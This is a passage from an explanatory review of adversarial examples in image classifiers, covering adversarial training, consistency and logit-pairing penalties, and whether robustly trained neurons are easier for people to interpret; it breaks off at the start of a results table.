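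Some adversarial images seem to contain no useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built attacks that exploit quirks of one classifier instead of properties of the data. Ilyas and colleagues report that he designed these attacks not to transfer to other classifiers, and that a new network couldn't learn to classify well from the altered images. They accept that such attacks exist and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability.

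Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question how real the hidden patterns are. They made a version of Tiny-ImageNet containing only non-robust features, taken from a normally trained classifier. They trained networks on it in several ways and tested how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. Networks trained with labels were 64.5% as accurate as networks trained the same way on the original images. For a contrastive method, which learns by matching altered copies of the same image instead of using labels, the figure was only 7.4%, compared with 77.5% when it was trained on robust features.

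Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training, not general properties of images. This doesn't make "bird head" an accurate name for the neuron, because a neuron in a classifier can still respond to a shortcut that helps only with labelling. But their conclusion does make it less likely that every sufficiently large network would dedicate a neuron to the pattern, whatever its training task.

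*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of recognizable things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless textures. An attacker could add such a part too faintly for people to see. If a neuron named "bird head" responded to beaks, its name would be too broad rather than completely wrong, and the neuron could still be unambiguous.

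### Telling the explanations apart

Each mechanism can cause vulnerability without the other. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, every input is genuine evidence for some class, and the attacks work because directions overlap. In the example with birds and teapots, a hidden texture causes the vulnerability without any overlap. To find out which mechanism affects a real neuron, researchers need to observe effects that would differ between the two.

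Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful but non-robust feature covers both cases, so showing that the neuron's response fits it won't settle the question. A bird-head detector contaminated by 800 unrelated features still correlates with the label "bird", and a small change can overwhelm it. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows a useful robust feature to combine with useless non-robust ones in this way, and they credit the point to Goh. They answer that if the attacks had changed only useless features, a network trained on their relabelled images couldn't have learned to classify ordinary photographs.

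Researchers could run a similar experiment on one neuron. They would alter photographs of other things until the bird-head neuron fired, label them "bird", and train a new network on these and a set of photographs labelled "not bird". The "not bird" photographs would need comparable alterations, so that the network couldn't separate the two groups just by detecting which had been altered. If the network then recognized ordinary birds, the changes must have contained a real clue to birds. If it did no better than chance, the neuron was probably not responding to a hidden bird pattern.

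Success would not rule out interference, though. Elhage and colleagues found that when a layer has too many features to keep the directions of those that occur together at right angles, these directions tend to lie side by side. If feathers and beaks overlap with the bird-head direction for this reason, an attack through interference would add faint feathers and beaks to the image. These are real clues to birds, so the hidden pattern and the interfering features would be the same.

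Changing the network's width and its training data separately would also help distinguish the two causes. If interference is the main cause, a wider network trained on the same data should be harder to attack. If hidden patterns are the main cause, removing them from the data should make the network harder to attack even when its width stays the same. Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them by rebuilding each training image from the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network that was much more robust to attack.

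That result fits the hidden-pattern explanation, but a network with fewer patterns to learn also has fewer features to store, so interference might have fallen too. Li and colleagues also found that much of this robustness disappeared under stronger attacks. A clearer test would remove the patterns and narrow the network so that the number of features per dimension stayed the same.

The two mechanisms can also operate in the same network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial images that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. One altered teapot might excite the bird-head neuron through a real bird pattern that people can't see, and another through hundreds of features unrelated to birds.

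## Training neurons to respond the same way to altered images

To make neurons more consistent, Dong and colleagues added adversarial images to a network's training and penalized the network for responding differently to an image and its altered copy. This approach requires a way to produce images in which a small change makes the bird-head neuron fire, but no explanation of why the change has that effect.

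### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on a set of photographs small. In adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues define it, the worst altered version of each photograph takes the photograph's place:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner problem, the attacker holds the network fixed and looks for the change $\delta$, within the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$, that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to choose weights that keep this worst-case loss low. If the loss is close to zero for every allowed change to an image, no allowed attack on that image can succeed.

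Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate the solution with an attack such as FGSM or PGD. They then train the network on the altered image with its correct label. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for improving the whole objective. Networks with ReLU don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, but the loss on adversarial images fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained this way.

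The results of this training depend on the attack used and the size of the network. Networks trained on images with large FGSM changes learned to handle those images, but they did poorly on ordinary ones and had no resistance to PGD. When the changes are small, FGSM finds images close to those that PGD finds, so it can be good enough for training. Very small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label.

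PGD training lowers accuracy on unaltered images, even in large networks. A wide ResNet labelled 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after PGD training. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% when the test images were altered by 20 steps of PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

### The consistent loss

Adversarial training corrects only the network's output. The bird-head neuron could still fire for an altered teapot, as long as later layers made up for the error. Dong and colleagues therefore added the consistent loss, which penalizes the distance between a layer's response to an image and its response to the adversarial version. The full objective in their 2019 paper is

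$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x^* \in S(x)} \ell(\theta, x^*, y) + \max_{x' \in S(x)} d\big(\phi_\theta(x), \phi_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of allowed altered versions of $x$, $\phi_\theta$ gives the activations of the chosen layer, and $d$ is a distance. The two inner problems can have different solutions. $x^*$ is the altered image with the highest loss on the true label, while $x'$ is the one that changes the layer's activations most.

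Solving both would mean two attacks on every photograph, so Dong and colleagues ran only the first and used $x^*$ in place of $x'$. They also added a term for the unaltered photograph. The loss they actually minimised is

$$\alpha\,\ell(\theta, x, y) + (1 - \alpha)\,\ell(\theta, x^*, y) + \beta\, d\big(\phi_\theta(x), \phi_\theta(x^*)\big)$$

The weight $\alpha$ divides the label loss between ordinary and adversarial images, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the consistent loss.

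Using $x^*$ instead of the worst case $x'$ weakens the penalty, because the distance for $x^*$ can never be larger. A change that made the bird-head neuron fire without making a wrong label more likely could escape the penalty, even though the altered image would be what Dong and colleagues call a singular point.

### One training step

With the 2017 settings, a training step goes like this:

1. Run a photograph of a teapot through the network. Record the loss on the label "teapot" and the activations in the last convolutional layer.
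2. Pick a wrong target class, such as "bird". Change the photograph in ten small steps, each of which uses the sign of the gradient to lower the loss on "bird".
3. Run the altered photograph through the network. Record the loss on the correct label, "teapot", and the activations in the same layer.
4. Add the two losses, each with a weight of 0.5, to the squared distance between the two sets of activations, with a weight of 0.1.
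5. Shift all the weights in the network slightly in the direction that lowers this total.

Suppose the loss is 0.4 for the original image and 3.0 for the altered version, and the squared distance is 12. The total loss is $0.2 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.9$. If the attack raised the bird-head neuron from 0 to 3 at one position, that change contributes 9 of the 12, which adds 0.9 of the 2.9.

In 2017, Dong and colleagues applied this procedure to networks already trained to classify ImageNet. In 2019, they replaced the ten-step targeted attack with FGSM. The 2019 paper doesn't give $\alpha$, $\beta$ or the layer the penalty applies to, and neither paper gives the size of the changes made to images during training.

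### What the penalty can change

The consistent loss contains no information about concepts. If the bird-head neuron fires for an altered teapot but not for the original, the loss falls whether the neuron stops firing for the altered teapot or starts firing for the original too. Only the label losses favour the first solution.

The penalty therefore acts on instability, not on mixture, so it is unsurprising that training didn't raise the consistency score on ordinary images.

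A network could also lower the penalty without becoming more stable. If it divided every activation in the layer by ten and multiplied the next layer's weights by ten, it would produce the same labels, but the squared distance would be a hundred times smaller. This rescaling can't explain an improvement in the consistency score if the score uses each neuron's top images, because their order stays the same. It can't explain a change in the 2017 distance ratios either, because the factor cancels out.

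### Results in 2019

The table compares normal networks with networks that had the special training. The first number in each cell is for the normal network.

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean consistency score, ordinary images | 0.0162 → 0.0161 | 0.0296 → 0.0287 | 0.0261 → 0.0251 |
| Mean consistency score, adversarial images | 0.0116 → 0.0121 | 0.0187 → 0.0220 | 0.0133 → 0.0206 |
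| Neurons matching an object, ordinary images | 17.2% → 16.4% | 34.6% → 30.9% | 33.8% → 33.8% |
| Neurons matching an object, adversarial images | 10.2% → 11.3% | 6.4% → 17.4% | 6.1% → 6.8% |
| Neurons matching a texture, ordinary images | 13.3% → 20.7% | 11.9% → 18.0% | 12.7% → 21.3% |
| Neurons matching a texture, adversarial images | 12.1% → 18.8% | 2.9% → 14.1% | 4.3% → 15.0% |
| Correct labels, ordinary images | 54.6% → 43.9% | 68.2% → 62.6% | 66.3% → 54.0% |
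| Correct labels, FGSM images | 4.4% → 17.5% | 8.6% → 25.6% | 4.4% → 27.6% |

On adversarial images, the effective number of unrelated classes for the average ResNet neuron fell from 75 to 49. For VGG-16 it fell from 53 to 45, and for AlexNet only from 86 to 83. AlexNet had the least room for improvement because attacks already disturbed its last convolutional layer less.

The training nearly tripled the share of VGG-16 neurons that matched an object on attacked images, though this was still only a little over half the share on ordinary images. On attacked images, the share of ResNet neurons matching an object hardly changed, but the share matching any concept rose from 12.2% to 26.7%. Textures account for about three quarters of that gain.

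More neurons also responded to textures in ordinary images in all three networks, so the training changed what neurons respond to as well as how stably they respond. This may be why the consistency score on ordinary images fell slightly, since texture neurons tend to score low even when they are reliable.

ResNet had the largest gain in consistency score but almost no gain in object neurons, perhaps because the two tests used different attacks. The consistency score comes from FGSM images, the kind the network was trained on, while the concept matches come from a stronger, iterated attack. ResNet's object neurons may have learned to withstand the training attack but not the stronger one. Running both tests with both attacks would show whether this is right.

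### Old adversarial images and new ones

The 2017 results look much better. On adversarial images, the average distance ratio $r_1$ returned almost exactly to its normal value of 1:

| | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1$, distance from own class | 1.07 → 0.98 | 1.26 → 0.99 | 1.34 → 0.98 |
| $r_2$, distance from target class | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.73 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.87 |
| Correct labels, ordinary images | 54.5% → 49.9% | 68.2% → 62.8% | 66.4% → 64.2% |
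| Correct labels, adversarial images | 0.3% → 41.4% | 0.3% → 45.7% | 0.02% → 46.4% |

The neurons' top images also showed similar things in the ordinary and adversarial sets, and neurons with high consistency scores no longer followed the target label. Accuracy fell by 2 to 5 percentage points, less than in 2019. Dong and colleagues describe the drop as 1 to 4 points, but their figure is for how often the correct label is among the network's five best guesses.

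However, Dong and colleagues tested the trained networks on the same 500,000 adversarial images as before, which they had designed to fool the original networks and had not adjusted to the new weights. Such a test can be much easier than an attack on the trained network itself. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 86.0% of images that seven steps of PGD had altered to fool a normally trained copy, but only 50.0% when the same attack targeted the network directly.

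An appendix to the 2017 paper reports a new attack on the trained networks, using FGSM. When the attack changed each pixel by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255, AlexNet and ResNet labelled about 21% of images correctly and VGG-16 labelled 48%. With a change of 5, AlexNet and ResNet labelled 4% correctly and VGG-16 labelled 10%. Dong and colleagues give no distance ratios or top images for these attacks.

The 2017 results show that the neurons stopped responding to a particular set of altered images. But showing that singular points have become hard to find would require searching for new ones.

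### FGSM as a test

The 2019 paper improves on this by making new FGSM images for each network. But FGSM is a weak attack, and a network that resists it can still be easy to fool with other attacks. In *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 with a similar one-step attack. The network correctly labelled 26.7% of FGSM images but only 1.05% of PGD images.

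The attacks in the 2019 accuracy test were also small, with a change of 1 per pixel, presumably on the same scale of 0 to 255. At that size, FGSM may approximate PGD, so the training could have produced some real resistance, but the best network still mislabelled more than 70% of the images.

Another problem is that untargeted FGSM often changes the predicted class to a similar one. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) used targeted attacks on ImageNet for this reason. If the prediction changes from beagle to foxhound, for example, neurons that respond to dogs can keep firing.

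The comparison between the normal and trained networks is also uneven, because FGSM failed to fool the normal ResNet on 4% of images and the trained one on 28%. Failed attacks should disturb the neurons less, so they probably account for part of the rise in the consistency score. Scoring each network only on images that fooled it would show whether the trained network's neurons are more stable during a successful attack.

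### The missing run without the consistent loss

Neither paper reports a network trained with $\beta = 0$, that is, with adversarial training but without the consistent loss. Dong and colleagues compare their method only with normal training, so their results don't show which part of the method made the neurons more consistent.

Adversarial training alone would probably have some effect, especially in ResNet-18. An attack can hardly change that network's label without disturbing its last convolutional layer, so training that protects the label should make the layer more stable. VGG-16's extra fully connected layers make it easier to correct the label while the convolutional neurons stay unstable, so the consistent loss might matter more there.

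Zhang, Liu and colleagues confirmed that adversarial training stabilizes neurons without a penalty on their activations. They define a neuron's sensitivity as its average change between ordinary images $x_i$ and adversarial versions $x_i'$:

$$\sigma(n) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big\| n(x_i) - n(x_i') \big\|_1$$

Here $n(x_i)$ is the neuron's full activation map, and the double bars denote the sum of absolute differences over all positions. The researchers compared a normal VGG-16 with one trained on CIFAR-10 images altered by PGD. Under attack, almost every neuron in the layers they show was much less sensitive in the adversarially trained network.

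Unlike the measure that Guo and colleagues used on single neurons, $\sigma$ isn't divided by the spread of a neuron's normal responses. A neuron with large activations will therefore tend to have a high sensitivity, and a network that shrinks all its activations will appear more stable. Smaller activations could account for some of the reduction.

Adversarial training may also make neurons stable only against attacks. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues added artificial fog to the images, neurons in most layers of the adversarially trained network changed more than those in the normal one. They take this as further evidence that sensitive neurons make a network less accurate. But the accuracies in their text are 55.6% for the adversarially trained network and 33.6% for the normal one, which contradicts this. Either the two figures are swapped or sensitivity is a poor guide to accuracy in fog.

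### Penalties on outputs and on selected neurons

Other researchers have combined adversarial training with similar penalties, and some ran the comparison that Dong and colleagues left out. The methods differ in what they compare between an image and its altered version.

Kannan and colleagues compare logits, the last layer's outputs before softmax. If $z(x)$ is the list of logits for image $x$, adversarial logit pairing adds the penalty

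$$\beta\,\| z(x) - z(x^*) \|_2^2$$

Their argument is much like Dong and colleagues'. Adversarial training trains the network to classify an altered cat as a cat, but not to represent it similarly to the particular cat in the original photograph. They suggest pairing activations from earlier layers as future work, but Dong and colleagues had done this the year before.

A second method, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

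$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the border between classes for an attacker to push them across.

Reducing one part can increase the other. One example is a line divided into stripes that alternate between two classes, each stripe as wide as the largest change an attacker can make. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly makes no natural errors, but an attacker can fool it everywhere. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Real images may not be arranged like this, but the example shows that some loss of accuracy like that of Dong and colleagues' networks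 can be unavoidable.

TRADES has one term for each part of the error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes the version for more than two classes. In the notation used here, its loss for one image is

$$\ell(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x')\,\|\,p_\theta(x)\big)$$

where $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The attack in TRADES maximises the penalty itself, and the true label plays no part in it. This is the second inner problem in Dong and colleagues' full objective, the one they skipped, except that TRADES applies it to the output instead of a hidden layer.

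Zhang, Liu and colleagues stayed with hidden layers but penalized only the most sensitive tenth of the neurons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sns}} = \sum_{l} \sum_{n \in \Omega_l} \| n(x) - n(x') \|_1$$

Here $\Omega_l$ is the set of most sensitive neurons in layer $l$. In VGG-16, they applied the penalty to the last six convolutional layers and left the earlier layers fixed. They also marked which parts of an image excited neurons in a late layer. Under attack, the regions for the three most sensitive neurons moved from recognizable things to the background, while those for the three least sensitive neurons hardly moved.

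Restricting the penalty to sensitive neurons seems to help. Without adversarial label training, a VGG-16 with this restricted penalty labelled 17.0% of PGD images correctly, compared with 9.3% when the penalty covered every neuron in the same layers. Dong and colleagues' consistent loss covers every neuron in its layer, so much of its effect may fall on neurons that were already stable.

### How much the penalties add

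Kannan and colleagues reported that adding logit pairing to adversarial training raised ImageNet accuracy under attack from 3.9% to 27.9%. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) found much smaller gains under stronger attacks, which ran PGD with more steps, many step sizes and many random restarts.

Mosbach and colleagues explain that pairing penalties can make the loss surface bumpy. An attack that follows the gradient then gets stuck on a small bump, so the network seems robust although adversarial images exist nearby. A Tiny ImageNet network released by Kannan and colleagues labelled 31.8% of images correctly under a ten-step attack, but 3.6% under a 400-step attack with 100 restarts. Mosbach and colleagues also report that Engstrom and colleagues reduced the accuracy of another logit-pairing network to 0.6%. That network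 was trained on full ImageNet without adversarial images in its label loss.

The table shows the accuracy of networks under PGD with and without a penalty. Training always used equal parts ordinary and adversarial images ($\alpha = 0.5$). The first three rows are from Mosbach and colleagues, and the last two are from Zhang, Liu and colleagues.

| Images and network | Penalty | Without penalty | With penalty |
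|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, LeNet | Logits | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 20-layer ResNet | Logits | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 50-layer ResNet | Logits | 9.4% | 13.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | Sensitive neurons | 46.0% | 48.5% |
| 200 ImageNet classes, AlexNet | Sensitive neurons | 26.4% | 28.5% |

The penalties add between about 2 and 4 percentage points. The two CIFAR-10 rows aren't comparable, because Mosbach and colleagues allowed changes twice as large. When they trained only on adversarial images, logit pairing made little difference on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet and lowered the result for handwritten digits by about 2 points.

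The last two rows come closest to the missing run because the penalty applies to neurons in hidden layers. They are an imperfect substitute, since Zhang, Liu and colleagues started their penalized networks from normally trained ones and attacked them with only ten steps of PGD, so a bumpy loss surface could account for some of the gain. Most of the accuracy under attack still clearly comes from adversarial training. Without it, the penalty on sensitive neurons raised VGG-16's accuracy under attack from zero to 17.0%, far below the 46.0% for adversarial training alone.

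If the consistent loss behaves similarly, most of the change in Dong and colleagues' networks came from training on adversarial images. But this inference is based on accuracy, and a penalty on activations might stabilize neurons more than it stabilizes labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues found some sign of this, since their penalty made neurons in the late layers much less sensitive than adversarial training did.

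### Alignment methods in 2026

Researchers still use penalties of this kind, often calling them "alignment". *Robust Alignment* (2026) attributes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness to a mismatch between an image's features and the network's internal representation of it, especially for images near the border between classes. It proposes that adversarial training should aim to align the two.

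*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) tests the components of its method separately, which Dong and colleagues' papers do not. The method, HICAT, has one component that corrects the logits and another that changes how features are arranged in the network's internal space. Each component alone improved an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and using both worked best.

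HICAT also sets the strength of these components separately for each image, based on an estimate of the network's bias on it. In a wider ResNet, this raised accuracy from 53.0% to 54.6% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and from 83.5% to 85.9% on ordinary images. In 2017, Dong and colleagues used one fixed $\beta$ for every image, and might have lost less accuracy with a weight that varied. HICAT's ablation measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether alignment makes any single neuron respond to fewer unrelated things.

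## Whether consistent neurons make a network easier to interpret

Dong and colleagues trained neurons to respond consistently because they wanted networks that people can interpret. "More interpretable" could mean at least three things here:

- **Stable names.** A neuron that fires for bird heads in ordinary photographs also fires only for bird heads in altered ones.
- **Nameable neurons.** More of the network's neurons match a concept that people have a word for, judged on ordinary photographs.
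- **Predictable neurons.** A person who has studied a neuron can tell which new images will activate it.

A network can have one of these properties without the others. A neuron might respond reliably to a texture that nobody has a word for, and people could still learn from examples to predict when it responds. The name of the bird-head neuron in VGG-16 fits the photographs that activate it most, but it no longer fits after an attack.

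Dong and colleagues' training made the names given to neurons more stable, at least in VGG-16. On ordinary photographs, it led to more texture neurons but no more object neurons. Neither result shows whether people could predict the neurons' responses any better.

### Simpler detectors after adversarial training

*The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) is the most detailed study of how adversarial training affects neurons on ordinary images. The researchers compared standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and a 50-layer ResNet with versions they had trained only on adversarial images. They made these images with seven steps of PGD, changing each image by at most 3 in L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For pixel values from 0 to 1, this is about 2/255 per value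 if the change is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image.

The training made the networks much harder to fool, but they lost 17 to 26 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images:

| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, ordinary images | 56.52% → 39.83% | 69.78% → 43.57% | 76.13% → 57.90% |
| Correct labels, PGD images | 0.18% → 22.27% | 0.08% → 31.23% | 0.35% → 36.11% |

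Chen and colleagues then ran Network Dissection on 1,152 channels in AlexNet, 5,808 in GoogLeNet and 3,904 in ResNet-50, and labelled each channel with the concept that had the highest IoU. In GoogLeNet, adversarial training raised the number of colour detectors by 102% and texture detectors by 34%, and reduced the number of object detectors by 20% and part detectors by 26%. In AlexNet, colour detectors rose by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. In each network, about 10 to 15% of the channels switched to detecting a colour or a texture.

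The remaining object detectors also changed. The robust AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors, 13 fewer cat detectors and 11 fewer person detectors than the standard one, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings.

These counts don't show that more neurons became nameable. Chen and colleagues describe a procedure that labels every channel, however poor the match, so a gain in one category has to be a loss in another. Dong and colleagues' results are more useful here because they report the share of all neurons that match each kind of concept. In their networks, the share matching textures rose by more than the share matching objects fell. Training for stability may therefore make more neurons nameable, but the new names are mostly for simple things such as textures.

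### Fewer concepts per neuron

Chen and colleagues measured how varied a neuron's inputs are with a diversity score, the number of concepts with which the neuron had an IoU of at least 0.01. In AlexNet, the average score was 26.07 after standard training and 22.43 after adversarial training, a fall of 14%. ResNet-50 showed a similar trend.

This is fairly weak evidence that adversarial training reduces mixture as well as instability. The IoU cut-off of 0.01 is very low. A neuron's mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so a randomly placed mask would have an IoU of about 0.005 with any common concept, and a neuron needs only about twice that to count as detecting the concept. The 26 concepts are also not all unrelated, since several labels can cover the same pixels.

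The shift to simpler detectors may explain part of the fall. A dog detector overlaps with labels for dogs, heads, legs and several colours, while a sky detector overlaps with few labels besides "sky" and "blue". Replacing dog detectors with sky detectors would lower the average count even if no neuron became less ambiguous. Comparing diversity scores among neurons with the same label would remove this effect.

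Chen and colleagues made a comparison of this kind by eye, looking at the top 49 images for the channels that best matched "striped" in each layer of the two AlexNets. The standard network's channels also responded to curly patterns and dog faces. The robust network's channels responded mainly to plain edges and vertical bars in the early layers, and to grids and zebras in the last one. This suggests that neurons with the same label become more uniform, although the comparison covers only a few chosen channels.

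They also argue that because robust neurons fire for fewer concepts, an attacker has strictly fewer ways to manipulate them. That doesn't follow from the diversity score, which is measured only on ordinary images.

Training for stability may not be the only way to produce simpler detectors. Chen and colleagues also examined a ResNet-50 trained on photographs whose original textures had been replaced at random. Although this network was not trained on adversarial images, it also had more colour and texture detectors and fewer object and part detectors than a standard one. After further training on ordinary ImageNet, many of the object and part detectors came back. The kind of detector a network learns seems to depend on which clues are reliable in its training images.

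### Whether a simpler detector explains more

A simple detector is easier to check than a complex one. To test whether a neuron detects vertical stripes, a researcher can draw stripes at different angles and widths, as Olah and colleagues did with curves. This method can't fully test a dog detector, because dogs can look too many different ways to draw them all.

A network of simple detectors isn't necessarily easier to understand. The input is an extreme case. Each number in an image has one exact meaning, such as the amount of red at a certain position, but knowing these meanings doesn't explain why a network labels the image "beagle". If a network has fewer neurons for dogs but still has to distinguish 120 breeds, more of the explanation of how it identifies a breed has to come from how its simple detectors combine.

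The robust networks illustrate the problem, because they had more texture detectors than standard networks but relied less on texture. Chen and colleagues tested both kinds on pictures with conflicting clues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When the networks named either the shape or the texture, standard ones chose the shape 25% of the time and robust ones 67%, averaged over the three designs. The robust networks also performed worse when the researchers cut photographs into squares and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but preserves textures.

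To find out how this is possible, Chen and colleagues set one channel at a time to zero and counted how many of these pictures received a different label. One channel in the standard AlexNet matches the texture "spiralled" and responds to round things, including clocks and car wheels. Without it, the network changed its answer for 18 pictures that it had labelled by shape and 22 that it had labelled by texture. In the robust AlexNet, the channels with texture labels mattered about equally for both kinds of picture. A texture label can therefore correctly describe what excites a neuron but be misleading about what the network uses it for. Chen and colleagues warn that a single label doesn't fully describe a neuron.

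Adversarial training produces a different network, so the neurons of a robust ResNet-50 don't explain the decisions of a standard one. A hospital that uses the standard version would have to switch to the robust one, and accuracy would fall from 76% to 58% if the drop on its own images were as large as on ImageNet.

### What people can predict

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) directly tested whether people can predict which images activate a neuron more. Each participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate a neuron and nine that activate it as little as possible. The references are either photographs or synthetic images from feature visualization. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each end of the neuron's activation range, and picks the one that activates it more. Guessing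 would be correct 50% of the time.

They compared nine networks, including GoogLeNet, newer and larger designs, networks trained on 400 million captioned images, and a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They chose 84 neurons at random from each network and collected 30 answers per neuron. About 76,000 answers passed their quality checks.

With photographs as references, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than GoogLeNet. The robust ResNet-50 did not stand out, which suggests that adversarial training had not removed much of the mixture that people notice in photographs. However, Zimmermann and colleagues designed the study to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so they could have missed a smaller improvement.

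With synthetic references, the robust ResNet-50 did significantly better than the standard one and every other network tested this way except GoogLeNet. The usual explanation is that feature visualization and adversarial attacks both follow the gradient to raise an activation. In a standard network this tends to produce patterns that look like noise, while in a robust network the pattern has to be larger and more visible. Adversarial training therefore made the neurons easier to visualize. But photographs were still far more helpful than synthetic images, even for the robust network, so anyone who has photographs may gain little from adversarial training.

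### Harder trials and a shortcut

The 80% applies to the easiest version of the test, in which the two new photographs come from the extremes of each neuron's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for the standard ResNet-50 and one trained on captioned images, using photographs from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activation instead of the top. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic references, it was close to chance. Neurons that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict in the harder trials.

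The activations form a single smooth distribution without a separate peak at the top, so the harder photographs don't seem to belong to a different mode of response. People had apparently learned what activates a neuron most strongly, but not how it behaves in general. The robust network was not included in these trials, though they would be a better place to look for an advantage, because a neuron's top images are least informative about its moderate responses.

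Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the test. They replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's range, which contain almost no information about what excites it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They could do this by elimination, because if the weakly activating references all show corn and one of the two new photographs does too, the other is the better choice.

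The shortcut affects comparisons between networks. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the vision transformer 80%, but subtracting each network's baseline reverses the order, with ResNet-50 23 points above its baseline and the transformer about 27. This correction is rough, because people may use elimination less when the good references are available. Still, it shows that a difference of a few points between networks means little, including for the robust ResNet-50.

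Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel therefore replaced the participants with an automatic measure of how similar two images look. Colin and colleagues report that its results correlate with the human ones, and that networks differ mainly in how many neurons they have that are extremely hard to interpret. The 2024 study links these neurons to superposition. If so, two networks can have equally clear typical neurons while one has many more of the extremely hard ones, and a sample of 84 neurons may contain too few of these to reveal the difference.

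### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues designed two tests without a wrong option to eliminate. In both, a participant studies nine photographs that strongly activate a unit, maps of where the unit fires in each photograph, and a synthetic image. In the first test, the participant clicks on the place in a new photograph where the unit should fire. In the second, the participant describes in words what the unit responds to.

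To score a click, let $p$ be the share of pixels where the unit responds less strongly than at the clicked pixel, and let $p_\mu$ be the share where it responds less than its average over the image. For a click on an above-average pixel, the score is

$$s = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu}.$$

A click on a pixel with an average response therefore scores 0.5, whether the unit fires in one small spot or across half the image. If 80% of pixels have below-average responses and the participant clicks on one with a higher response than 95% of all pixels in the image, the score is 0.875.

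The units were directions found by sparse autoencoders in six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled photographs, and four were general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv2. Among models of the same size, which give the clearest comparison, the median click score was 86 out of 100 for the model trained with labels and between 71 and 80 for the general-purpose ones. People's descriptions of the units in the model trained with labels also agreed more with one another. None of the six models had adversarial training.

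These results suggest that a monosemantic direction is not always understandable. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to find directions with one meaning each, yet people understood the directions from some models much better than those from others. In the models where people did well, the units tended to fire in small, well-defined regions. With only six models, though, that correlation could easily have another cause.

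Participants' confidence did not reliably reflect how well they understood the units. They were most confident about DINOv2's units, which had the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. A name that seems obvious, such as "bird head", may be wrong even for ordinary photographs.

### Whether cleaner features make a network more robust

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) reversed the earlier question of whether robust networks have cleaner neurons. In *Beyond Interpretability*, they asked whether cleaner features make a network more robust. They used an 18-layer ResNet trained without labels to match altered copies of the same image. To get cleaner features, they either added a ReLU to the network's output during training, so that features couldn't be negative and most stayed at zero, or applied a sparse autoencoder to the trained network.

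They then trained a simple classifier on each set of features, after changing a share of the training labels at random. The table gives the accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes:

| Wrong labels in training | Original features | Sparse autoencoder | Non-negative features |
|---|---|---|---|
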